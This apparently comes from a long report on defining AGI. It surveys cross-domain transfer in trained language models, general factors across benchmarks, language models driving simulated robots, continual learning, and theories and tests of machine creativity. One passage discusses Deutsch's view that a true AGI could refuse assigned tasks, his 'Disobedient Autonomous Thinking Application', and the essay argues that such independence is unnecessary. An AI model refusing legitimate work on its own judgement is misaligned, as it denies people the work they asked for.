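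The effect of training in one domain on performance in others can vary between models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. The models came from different makers, and only Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions.

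Cheng and colleagues explain these results by saying that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses each of its strategies. Suppose a model uses algebra on half of all problems and a systematic search on the other half, and carries out both perfectly. If practice in mathematics raises its use of algebra to 90%, its scores in other domains will rise from 50% to 90% on tasks that only algebra can solve and fall from 50% to 10% on tasks that only a search can solve, even though it has learned nothing new.

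The Qwen model answered each of 240 questions 16 times before training and 16 times after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question, although the original model might have used it in a larger sample. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, training raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On most mathematics tests, that share fell even though the model got more answers right on the first attempt.

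A student model can learn from a teacher model's feedback on its answers. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) finds that students taught this way with only programming or science questions usually improve at mathematics too. The choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions, so the improvement may come from the teacher's mathematical ability rather than from transfer between subjects.

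These experiments show that practice in one domain can help in another, but mostly where the model already had some relevant ability. Yang, Huan and Cheng tested models with only 4 to 14 billion parameters, and much larger ones may transfer more.

### One factor behind many scores

Other research compares the scores of many models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability.

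Several groups have looked for a common factor behind such scores, as psychologists did with human mental tests. In the data behind Epoch AI's index, the largest factor accounts for about half of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports 90% for 19 models on five. The usual figure for people is 40% to 60%. *AGC-Bench* (2026) also finds a dominant factor in tests of creativity, where it accounts for 81.5% of the variation across 83 models.

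The percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different tests and methods. A 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts this finding with the single-factor results.

A large general factor can appear even when abilities do not transfer. Suppose three companies, with small, medium and large budgets, each build a system that routes each question to a specialist in its subject. The richest company buys the best specialist in every subject and the poorest buys the worst. Scores in chess, tax and Portuguese would then correlate perfectly across the three systems, although improving the chess specialist would never improve the tax one.

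Epoch AI similarly distinguishes between a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and a "contingent" world, where developers have to work on each ability separately but have the money to work on all of them. Benchmark scores would be roughly the same in both. In the contingent world, Kriuk's phrase "broader narrow intelligence" would fairly describe language models.

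The second-largest factor in Epoch AI's data is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. It separates models that are good at operating computers but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models that scored highest on this factor were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had focused on getting models to write software and carry out tasks, and this had not made them exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI says this factor is only borderline significant.

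Comparing models from different years also inflates the correlations, because a model from 2025 will do better than one from 2019 on almost any test, whatever the reason for the improvement. Models also learn from much of the same text. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the general factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. But the later group contained only four models, so the drop could easily be chance.

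### Language models in a robot's body

Controlling a robot looks like far transfer for a model that learned mainly from text, code and images. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Google researchers needed 130,000 robot demonstrations in 2023 to turn a vision-language model into a robot controller. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra could direct a robot's gripper itself and had briefly topped a robotics benchmark, ahead of specialised models, although it had to pause for seconds at a time to think.

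Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a more demanding test from November. Language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, a camera in its head and three-fingered hands. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes that differed in room, layout and details such as the melody.

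GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at the piano and abacus tasks and at fitting a part onto a cart. The models did much worse at household chores. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

In the test, going from the practice scenes to a new room with a new melody is near transfer. Five episodes are far too few to learn from scratch how to see, count, read a melody and move a humanoid's arms, so most of the ability must have come from earlier training. Applying that training to the robot is far transfer if the training contained little robotics, but outsiders don't know how much it contained.

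The failures suggest that knowledge transfers more easily than dexterity. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* ("Upset at the top robot arena RoboColiseum") reports a similar pattern in another simulated test. Four general models beat specialised robot programs at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised program at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one episode, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. When prompted to hold the handles, it lifted the pot without trouble.

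A language model's performance can also depend on how it controls the robot. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a separately trained controller. The specialists' advantage may also not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the top two places in its index of robot-control systems.

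### Is language the key to everything else?

Agüera y Arcas has a theory of why training on text should transfer so widely. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task. The term is modelled on computer science, where a problem is "complete" for a class of problems if solving it would provide a way to solve all the others. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Predicting the next word well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar.
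2. People can describe almost any task in words.
3. A system that has mastered language can therefore attempt almost any task that someone describes to it.

Some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Language is therefore a separate faculty in people, and mastering it is not the same as mastering everything else. Agüera y Arcas argues that this objection does not apply to language models, because they have no clear boundary between linguistic and reasoning abilities.

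The brain-damage evidence is a weaker objection than it first appears, because it shows that people can keep other abilities after losing language, while the theory is about whether a machine can gain those abilities through language. A stronger objection is that a model may be able to attempt a task without being able to do it. Qwen3-4B-Base could read the knights-and-knaves problems, but it solved only about 20% of them before it was trained on them, compared with 98% afterwards. A perfect predictor of text would have to solve them, since it would have to continue any correct solution, but real models are not perfect predictors. Some skills, possibly including laundry, are also hard to put into words.

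Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to "devour the entire Internet". He expects such a system to be more compact than a person and to learn better from much less reading. His objection is mainly about efficiency, but it also applies to transfer, because if a model has read about nearly everything, its breadth is weak evidence that learning one subject helped it with another.

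### Learning after release

A language model's parameters normally stop changing when its developer releases it. The model can use whatever is in its current input, but by default it carries nothing over to the next conversation. Continual learning is learning that persists after deployment and builds up over time without destroying earlier skills.

Training a model in one domain can weaken its skills in another. When Yang and colleagues' model was trained on mathematics after science, its science score fell by about a third. Researchers call severe losses of this kind catastrophic forgetting. A developer who let a model keep updating its parameters after deployment would risk the same problem, and might not notice which skill had been lost.

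Written notes are a safer alternative because they don't change the model's parameters. In the humanoid test, a model could take only its notes and code from practice into the new scenes. Each scored episode began from the same copy of those files, so a model could not carry what it learned from one scored episode to the next. Notes also suit some kinds of knowledge better than others, since it is much harder to write down how to pick up a wet towel than where the piano keys are.

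Whether a system without continual learning can be AGI depends on the definition. It fails Wang's definition, which requires a system to keep adapting as it gains experience. It can score at most 90% on the list by Hendrycks and colleagues. Under ARC Prize's definition, it would have to learn every skill a person can within a single session, which is hardly possible for skills that take people years. It might meet a definition based on paid work for short jobs, but not for jobs that depend on months of experience with the same clients.

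Under a transfer definition, completely disqualifying such a system seems too strict. Like the doctor in the previous section who can no longer learn, it can still apply old knowledge to new problems. But it loses what it learns when a session ends, so it can't apply those lessons in later sessions. Notes may restore some of this transfer. To measure how much, researchers could let a model keep its files through months of varied work, then compare its performance on an unfamiliar job with that of a copy without the files.

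## Whether creativity should be part of the definition

A system that kept its notes through months of work would gain experience but might still never have an original idea. The physicist David Deutsch considers the ability to create new explanations the defining feature of general intelligence, but new ideas account for less than 6% of the score in the ten-part list by Hendrycks and colleagues. Some of the disagreement comes from the word "creativity", which people apply to both a child's joke and the theory of relativity.

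### New to whom?

In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined a creative idea or artefact as one that is "new, surprising, and valuable". A random string of letters is probably new but has no value, and a correct tax return is valuable but unsurprising, so neither is creative by this definition.

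Boden distinguished two meanings of "new". An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before, so every H-creative idea is also P-creative. If a schoolgirl works out for herself that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, her idea is P-creative, although the Greeks knew it long before her.

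Surprising ideas come about in three ways, which Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, illustrated with examples from art and science:

- Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Physicists did this when they pictured the atom as a tiny solar system, with electrons in place of planets.
- Exploration finds new possibilities within an existing style or theory, which Boden called a conceptual space. A street artist may discover that her usual way of sketching can also capture the hint of a smile.
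- Transformation changes the rules of the space, so that people can have ideas the old rules excluded. If organic molecules have to be strings of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that rule and proposed that it was one.

The line between exploration and transformation is not sharp. Commenting on Boden's essay, the AI researcher Alan Bundy gave the example of rugby, where a team that finds a new tactic within the rules is exploring the game and the officials who amend the rules are transforming it. But the officials are also exploring a larger space of possible rules, guided by aims such as safety and excitement. Answering a similar argument, Boden argued that transformation is different because it changes some of the original rules. She conceded that someone still has to judge whether a change is fundamental or a tweak.

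The rarity of transformational creativity matters more for a definition of AGI. Boden pointed out that even Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring conceptual spaces they had opened in a few exceptional moments, so nearly everyone would fail a test that counted only transformational creativity.

Value is also a problem, because people disagree about it and change their minds. Ignaz Semmelweis's contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands, and Vincent van Gogh sold one painting in his lifetime. If a machine had to produce valuable H-creative ideas to count as AGI, it might not qualify until years after it had produced them.

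### Open-endedness

Boden's criteria apply to one idea at a time. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a related property, open-endedness, for systems that keep producing new things. A system is open-ended for an observer if that observer finds the sequence of its outputs, or "artifacts", both novel and learnable.

In the formal version, an observer studies the artifacts in order and tries to predict later ones. Let *L*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact *T* after seeing the first *t* artifacts, where *T* > *t*.

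- The system is novel if, for every *t* and *T*, there is a later artifact *T*′ such that *L*(*t*, *T*′) > *L*(*t*, *T*). An observer who stops studying at any point will always find something harder to predict further on.
- The system is learnable if, for every *T* and every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, *L*(*t*′, *T*) < *L*(*t*, *T*). Seeing more of the earlier artifacts always makes a given later one easier to predict.

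Some invented errors show the pattern:

| Artifacts studied | Error on artifact 10 | Error on artifact 20 | Error on artifact 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 5 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| 9 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Novelty makes the errors rise from left to right, and learnability makes them fall from top to bottom.

Random noise on a television screen fails the novelty condition, even though no two frames are alike. An observer can learn that every shade is equally likely at every point, and after that no frame is harder to predict than any other. A repeated pattern, such as a test card, also fails on novelty, because the observer soon predicts it perfectly. As an example that fails the learnability condition, Hughes and colleagues imagined someone switching a noisy television to an arbitrary new channel from time to time. Each switch may bring something new, but the earlier channels don't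 help the observer predict the next one.

Learnability is a strict condition because a single unhelpful artifact violates it. Hughes and colleagues suggested a weaker version in which further study only has to help with high probability.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which could learn nothing from the designs, or for an alien that already knew far more about flight. Open-endedness also depends on how long the observer watches. DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in a simulated world with 25 billion task variations, and its new abilities began to level off after about a month.

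A system can have either open-endedness or breadth without the other. During its training, AlphaGo produced a series of increasingly strong players. They made moves that professionals would hardly have considered, and people who studied those moves played better against the program, but later versions still beat them. AlphaGo was therefore open-ended for human experts, although it could only play Go. According to Hughes and colleagues, language models trained on a fixed dataset are general but not open-ended, because an observer who had fully learned the training data would find nothing new in their output.

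No person could be that observer, and Hughes and colleagues accepted that a language model might seem open-ended to someone with an ordinary memory. They also accepted that a model can go beyond its training data if it combines ideas in its current input and something outside the model checks the results. Their conclusion therefore applies more to a model on its own than to one that can run experiments and keep the findings.

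Hughes and colleagues claimed that open-endedness is essential for superintelligence, not for AGI. It would be far too strict a requirement for AGI, because someone can do a difficult job well for forty years without becoming more and more surprising. Even the claim about superintelligence needs care, because a machine could lose open-endedness by becoming more intelligent. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that if a system's work became too advanced for people to follow, it would stop being learnable and so stop being open-ended for them.

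Open-endedness also leaves out Boden's third criterion, value. A system could be open-ended while producing ever more obscure theorems that a mathematician could learn to predict but had no reason to want. The definition accounts for interest only through the observer's choice of what to predict.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing at Oxford, is sure that AGI is possible. As far as anyone knows, a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, and the brain is a physical object. In his essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he nevertheless wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He blamed bad philosophy. His argument there and in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* goes roughly like this:

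1. Knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. People guess at explanations, look for faults in them and keep the ones that survive.
2. Nobody can derive these guesses from data. Observations help people to choose between explanations but do not supply them.
3. People can create any explanation that anyone could create.
4. The ability to create explanations is therefore what makes an intelligence general, and a machine without it is not an AGI.

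The first premise comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Deutsch (2019) extended it from science to everyday learning in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. A prehistoric child who watched an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling had to guess what each action was for. Copying the movements without understanding them would not have produced a fire.

This is a good description of much of science and plausible for the child, but it is less convincing as an account of all learning. Deutsch included language, but language models have acquired grammar and a huge vocabulary through a procedure that only adjusts numbers to make the next word more likely. He could reply that the models do not grasp meaning as children do, or that they need far more text than any child hears. Either reply may be right, but the models have still learned to use language fluently without anything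 that looks much like conjecture.

The second premise is logically sound, because any finite set of observations fits many theories, just as 2, 4, 6, 8 can continue with 10 or 58. Deutsch made a similar point about Bayesian updating, which revises the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence arrives. Suppose a detective thinks that either the butler or the gardener is the murderer and gives each a probability of 50%. A footprint that is four times as likely if the butler did it raises the butler's probability to 80%. If the cook did it, however, updating will never identify her, because the detective gave her no probability at the start.

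Hutter's AIXI doesn't need to come up with new hypotheses, but only because it starts with every computable one. Anything with finite resources needs a way to generate new hypotheses.

But the premise excludes less than Deutsch thought. A program can make guesses that do not follow from the data, for example by altering old ideas at random, and then test them. Frieder's agents guessed at the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games and tested their guesses. This was conjecture and criticism on a very small scale, by language models that had learned from data. Deutsch could object that a person designed the procedure, but people also learn scientific method at school.

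Deutsch also doubts that probability is the right measure of a theory. *The Worldview of David Deutsch*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his argument that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other. The probability that both are exactly true is therefore zero, yet together they contain much of our deepest knowledge of physics. This shows that scientists want more from a theory than a high probability, but it leaves open whether a machine that calculates probabilities can have good theories.

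The third premise is that people are "universal explainers", an idea that *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* traces to the universality of computation. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, so Deutsch concluded that human brains can think anything an AGI can. The only limits are speed and memory, and technology can increase both.

The step from computing to explaining is the weakest in the argument. A patient person with enough paper could carry out every step of a program that designs microchips without understanding anything about microchips. The laptop running the chess engine is universal in the same sense, but it has never produced an explanation. Universality implies that a brain could run a program that creates any given explanation, but not that the brain contains such a program or would ever find one.

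The premise is also nearly impossible to check, because nobody can point to an explanation that is beyond everyone. A weaker version is well supported, since people have explained starlight, heredity and many other things that had no bearing on their ancestors' survival. That may be enough for Deutsch's argument, but it shows only that human thought is very broad, not that it is unlimited.

His conclusion also assumes that explanatory creativity is all or nothing. According to Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Deutsch has said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. In "Creative Blocks" he argued that humans have the ability and apes do not, so the secret must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA, and it could be a single idea. But human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees', and a few genetic changes that enlarged the brain could greatly increase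 an ability that apes already have a little of. Boden held that creativity is a matter of degree and part of ordinary intelligence. If she was right, a machine could approach AGI gradually, and today's AI may already be partway there.

### Most people never make a historic discovery

Hardly anyone has an important H-creative idea (one that is new in human history), so it would be absurd to require such ideas for general intelligence. Boden quoted the AI pioneer Seymour Papert's warning against the "superhuman human fallacy", the mistake of judging AI a failure because it cannot match the greatest human achievements, which most people cannot match either.

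Deutsch replies that everyone uses creativity to learn. He wrote that for hundreds of thousands of years, a typical generation invented nothing. He thinks people used their creativity to acquire the culture of their elders, who punished any departure from it. Children in those societies must still have been full of ideas, or they could not have learned to speak.

The history is speculative, and it leads Deutsch to the awkward conclusion that the adults in such societies had "in effect been reduced to AIs". Yet these people spoke languages, tracked animals, raised children and dealt with injuries and bad weather, so any criterion that makes their general intelligence doubtful is too strict. Deutsch can answer that they still had the capacity for new ideas but could no longer use it. But then a machine that never has a new idea might also have an unused capacity, and it would be hard to tell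 whether it did.

Requiring only P-creativity solves the problem for people, since everyone sometimes has an idea that is new to them. This requirement is harder to apply to a language model. The schoolgirl's teacher can be fairly sure that nobody has shown her the proof about triangles, but a model may have read almost any idea in its training data. Hidden prior knowledge is therefore a problem for tests of creativity, as it is for ARC-AGI.

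### Inventive but narrow

Creativity in one domain is not enough for general intelligence. AlphaGo found moves that were new, surprising and valuable, but it was still narrow AI. Harold Cohen, who created the older drawing program AARON, called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a "world-class" one, but the program could only make pictures.

Deutsch would not count such programs as creative in his sense, because they cannot question their goals. He wrote that an AGI could learn to win at chess, but could also refuse to play, give up a winning position for a more interesting one, or invent a different game. He argued that programmers have improved chess programs by increasingly restricting their search to promising moves, and that an AGI needs the opposite.

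This reply saves the criterion by adding breadth to it, since the system now has to be able to create explanations about anything. It also adds independence, and Deutsch suggested calling an AGI a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application". But it isn't clear why an AGI would need independence. An engineer who never refuses an assignment may solve as wide a range of problems as a rebellious one. An engineer who can't even imagine a different assignment is more limited, but because of a lack of imagination rather than obedience.

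### Search and good judgement

Creativity might also be just a search through possible ideas, combined with good judgement about which to keep. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Deutsch's essay *Creative blocks* argued that creativity has to be a form of search and that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out any shortcut. The theorem doesn't rule out shortcuts in a world with regular patterns, but the idea that creativity is a search doesn't depend on the theorem.

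Boden's examples support the idea that creativity depends mostly on judgement. A computer can combine stored ideas at random for ever, but almost all the results will be worthless. The program JAPE makes puns using a network of more than 30,000 linked word entries, templates for nine types of joke, and rules for choosing words that fit. One of its riddles was "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Without the rules for choosing words, most of its output would have been nonsense.

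Deutsch agreed that thinking is a search in the broadest sense, but objected that it has no fixed objective, because people invent and revise their objectives along the way. For example, many of Newton's contemporaries expected a proper explanation of gravity to say what pushed or pulled the planets. Physicists later accepted his theory without such a mechanism, and so changed their view of what an explanation had to do.

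But a program can search for objectives too, as the rugby officials did when they looked for better rules. Something has to guide that search, and for people it may be preferences from evolution and upbringing. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants to build a system of this general kind. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* describes his goal as an AI that handles variation, evaluation and selective retention on its own over long periods. This resembles conjecture and criticism, but Sutton treats it as an engineering problem.

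Even if creativity turns out to be search plus judgement, it could still belong in the definition. Doctors can explain digestion as chemistry and still need to know whether a patient's digestion works. Explaining creativity this way does affect whether it needs a separate test. Burnell and colleagues would measure only its ingredients. If a system did very well on all of them but never had a good new idea, they would have left something out.

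### Can anyone test for the process?

People, processes and products can all be called creative, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most definitions focus on the product. But Paul and Stokes argue in *Attributing Creativity* that a thing is creative only if the right kind of process produced it. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, they discuss AI art and add that real creativity expresses agency. On this view, one of two identical pictures could be creative and the other not.

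Deutsch's criterion also concerns the process. *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* summarizes the book's argument that no behavioural test can identify an AGI, because an observer cannot tell how much of the knowledge in an answer the program created and how much its makers put in. Deutsch added in 2019 that an AGI has no fixed, testable criterion for a correct output. He still expected people to recognize an AGI when they saw one.

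A criterion that depends on recognising AGI at sight cannot settle a disagreement about whether a particular system is AGI. There can still be evidence without a fixed test. In September 2025, Deutsch discussed a hypothetical case with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a public conversation described in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman imagined a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with general relativity, and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch considered this convincing evidence.

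The theory itself would be better evidence than the system's story of how it found it. A system trained on human writing could make up a plausible account of its own thinking, as people sometimes do. But the theory could not have been in the training data, because nobody had it yet. For less spectacular ideas, a developer who knows what a model was trained on can at least check whether the idea was already there.

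Claims about how a system produces its output are testable when they predict different behaviour. A student who has memorised a proof and one who has worked it out may write the same answer, but only the second is likely to cope when the teacher changes the question. If two systems would behave identically in every situation, no test could show that only one had real agency. That difference might matter when deciding who deserves credit for a painting, but it has no obvious place in a definition of how broad a system's abilities are.

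### Breadth as "mere coverage"

Others think breadth is the wrong place to start. Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, argue that a system without "generativity" has "mere coverage", however many tasks it can do. They define generativity as the ability to create new categories and rules and to say why they are better than the old ones. They also require a system to reconcile conflicting ideas and keep a consistent identity over time.

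In one thought experiment, Wang and Ji imagine an infinite library that contains every possible book. A machine called the oracle can instantly find the book with the correct answer to any question. Wang and Ji say that the oracle is not intelligent, because it creates nothing.

Finding the right book would still be a remarkable feat, however. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10<sup>143</sup> possible texts of just 100 characters, nearly all of them gibberish and many of the rest false. To pick out the right one, the oracle has to specify all 100 characters, which amounts to writing the text. The example therefore fits the theory that creativity is search plus judgement better than it fits Wang and Ji's own theory.

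Wang and Ji's example of real intelligence is a child who proposes a new rule for a game, that a ball hitting the wall counts for two points. The other children agree, and they keep changing the game together. The child is certainly being creative, but the rule combines ideas the children already had, namely balls, walls and points. Yet Wang and Ji dismiss the output of language models as recombination. Elsewhere they ask for something like Newton's concept of force, which very few children could supply. It is inconsistent to hold machines to this stricter standard but not the child.

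Their complaint about coverage is still partly right. When a system that routes tasks among a thousand specialists receives an unfamiliar task, someone has to come up with an idea the system does not yet contain, even if it is only how to combine two of the specialists.

### Four possible roles for creativity

Creativity could be sufficient for general intelligence, necessary for it, one ability among many, or irrelevant. The view that it is necessary has two very different versions, one requiring ideas that are new in history and the other requiring only ideas that are new to whoever has them. The table applies each position to AlphaGo, to a capable adult who never makes a historic discovery, and to an imaginary machine that matches people on every familiar task but never has an idea that is new to it.

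| Role of creativity | AlphaGo | Capable adult | Machine without new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | general | general | could be either |
| Necessary, new in history | could be either | not general | not general |
| Necessary, new to the thinker | could be either | may be general | not general |
| One ability among many | very low score | high score | high score with a gap |
| Irrelevant | narrow | general | general if familiar tasks are enough |

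Deutsch holds that the ability to create explanations is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, provided that it extends to every subject. Wang and Ji consider creativity necessary but also require two other conditions. Morris and colleagues include it among the many things for a benchmark to measure. Under definitions based on paid work, creativity matters only where someone would pay for it.

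Creativity in one domain is not sufficient for general intelligence, because AlphaGo played creatively but could only play Go. Historic discoveries should not be required either, since most capable adults never make one. It is much more reasonable to require ideas that are new to the thinker, because an unfamiliar problem often calls for one. Definitions based on efficient learning or transfer already include this modest kind of creativity implicitly, because they test systems on unfamiliar problems. A breadth definition that lists only familiar tasks does not, so a machine without new ideas could meet it.

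Whether to measure more ambitious creativity separately depends on what people want to know. A company that needs its invoices processed can ignore it, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether AI could carry on scientific research without people. A system might learn everything known in a field and still not see which question to ask next.

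## What AI systems have invented, and how creativity is tested

Most tests of machine creativity supply a question and judge the answer. AI's best-known discoveries came about in much the same way, including the 2026 proofs that settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics. But researchers also have to pose new problems and judge which ones matter, and there is much less evidence that AI can do either.

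### Tests of invention

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) turned her remark into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. A program passes if its designer cannot explain how it produced an output, provided that the program can repeat the process and the output did not result from a hardware fault.

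Whether a language model passes depends on what counts as an explanation. No model passes if a general account of how it learned is enough, but nearly every model, including the bad ones, passes if the designer has to trace a particular sentence through billions of parameters. The test was more useful when programmers wrote the rules. In 2014 Mark Riedl proposed a replacement, Lovelace 2.0, in which a judge asks for a story or picture that meets conditions the judge chooses, such as a plot where a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. Today's models can satisfy long lists of such conditions, so passing mainly shows that a system follows instructions well.

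Psychologists more often test divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. A typical task is to suggest unusual uses for a common object, like the pencil in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, compared 256 people with three chatbots. The chatbots scored higher on average, but the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. Those chatbots are now very old. A deeper weakness of the test is that one common scoring method rewards answers for being remote in meaning from the object, so a strange suggestion can score well even if nobody would want to use a pencil that way.

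Hassabis has proposed a much harder test. Developers would train a model only on what people knew up to about 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The training data could not contain the answer, and nobody would have to wait decades to find out whether the answer was valuable.

The test would be difficult to run, because much less text survives from before 1911 than leading models normally train on, and a single misdated document could reveal the answer. The cut-off year also greatly affects how much the model would have to work out for itself. Einstein had already proposed in 1907 that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1911 he calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend starlight. Mathematicians had also worked out the geometry of curved spaces by then. A model with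 a 1911 cut-off could therefore learn the problem and many of the tools for solving it from its training data, while a model with a 1904 cut-off would also have to identify the problem.

ARC Prize may test invention next. Its co-founder Mike Knoop said in March 2026 that it planned a new benchmark every year up to ARC-AGI-5, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), which would put ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. In its September report on GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize said only that it was "actively exploring" how its next benchmarks could evaluate "open-ended innovation" and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Innovation will be hard to score because designers can't list in advance all the inventions that would deserve a good mark. In ARC-AGI-3, the designers of each game know the goal and can count the moves needed to reach it.

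### Research ideas before and after the experiments

One way to test creativity is to have experts rate ideas without knowing who wrote them. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Forty-nine of them each wrote a research idea on one of seven topics, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. The team put all the ideas into the same style to hide who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers rated the AI's ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84. They rated the AI's ideas slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

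The researchers who wrote the human ideas probably did not submit their best. Most came up with a new idea for the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of all the ideas they had ever had.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned 43 experts to carry out ideas from either an AI or a person. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Compared with the scores the ideas had received before being carried out, the AI's scores fell much further than the human ones on novelty, excitement, and effectiveness. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

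This result matters to anyone who tests creativity by asking experts to judge ideas. The reviewers in the first study were well qualified, but their ratings partly reflected how good an idea sounded. The result is weaker evidence about current AI, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024.

### Many answers, few ideas

The system in the first study also repeated itself. It generated 4,000 short ideas for each topic, but only about 200 were not near-duplicates of others. That many different ideas would be impressive for a person, but the system had stopped producing new ones long before it reached 4,000.

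Different models also tend to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Almost all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Either metaphor might look creative in a single conversation. The lack of originality shows only when someone reads many answers together, which ordinary users don't do.

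The sameness can spread to human work. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories and gave some of the writers ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, and weaker writers gained the most. But those stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

Similarity among a model's attempts matters less when someone can recognise a good answer. In mathematics, a thousand similar attempts are enough if one contains a valid proof. Without such a check, a thousand copies of a model might all follow the same fashionable idea, whereas a thousand human researchers would at least make different mistakes.

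### Judging research proposals

Researchers call the ability to choose well among possible projects "research taste". The LessWrong post *TastyBench* defines it more broadly as the intuition and judgement that guide a researcher's open-ended decisions. The most direct test so far is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals where the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers said they were very confident. A model reads both proposals in a pair and predicts which one the researchers preferred.

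The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would quite often score 55%, so even 60% is weak evidence of skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at practical tasks, scored close to chance. Fable scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. The researchers think future models could match people.

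The human figure is an approximation too. Baig and colleagues estimated how often the preferred proposal would win if a different person scored each one. Among the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. It was only 53% before the researchers talked to each other and the team removed the less certain cases. Some early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from someone misreading the proposal.

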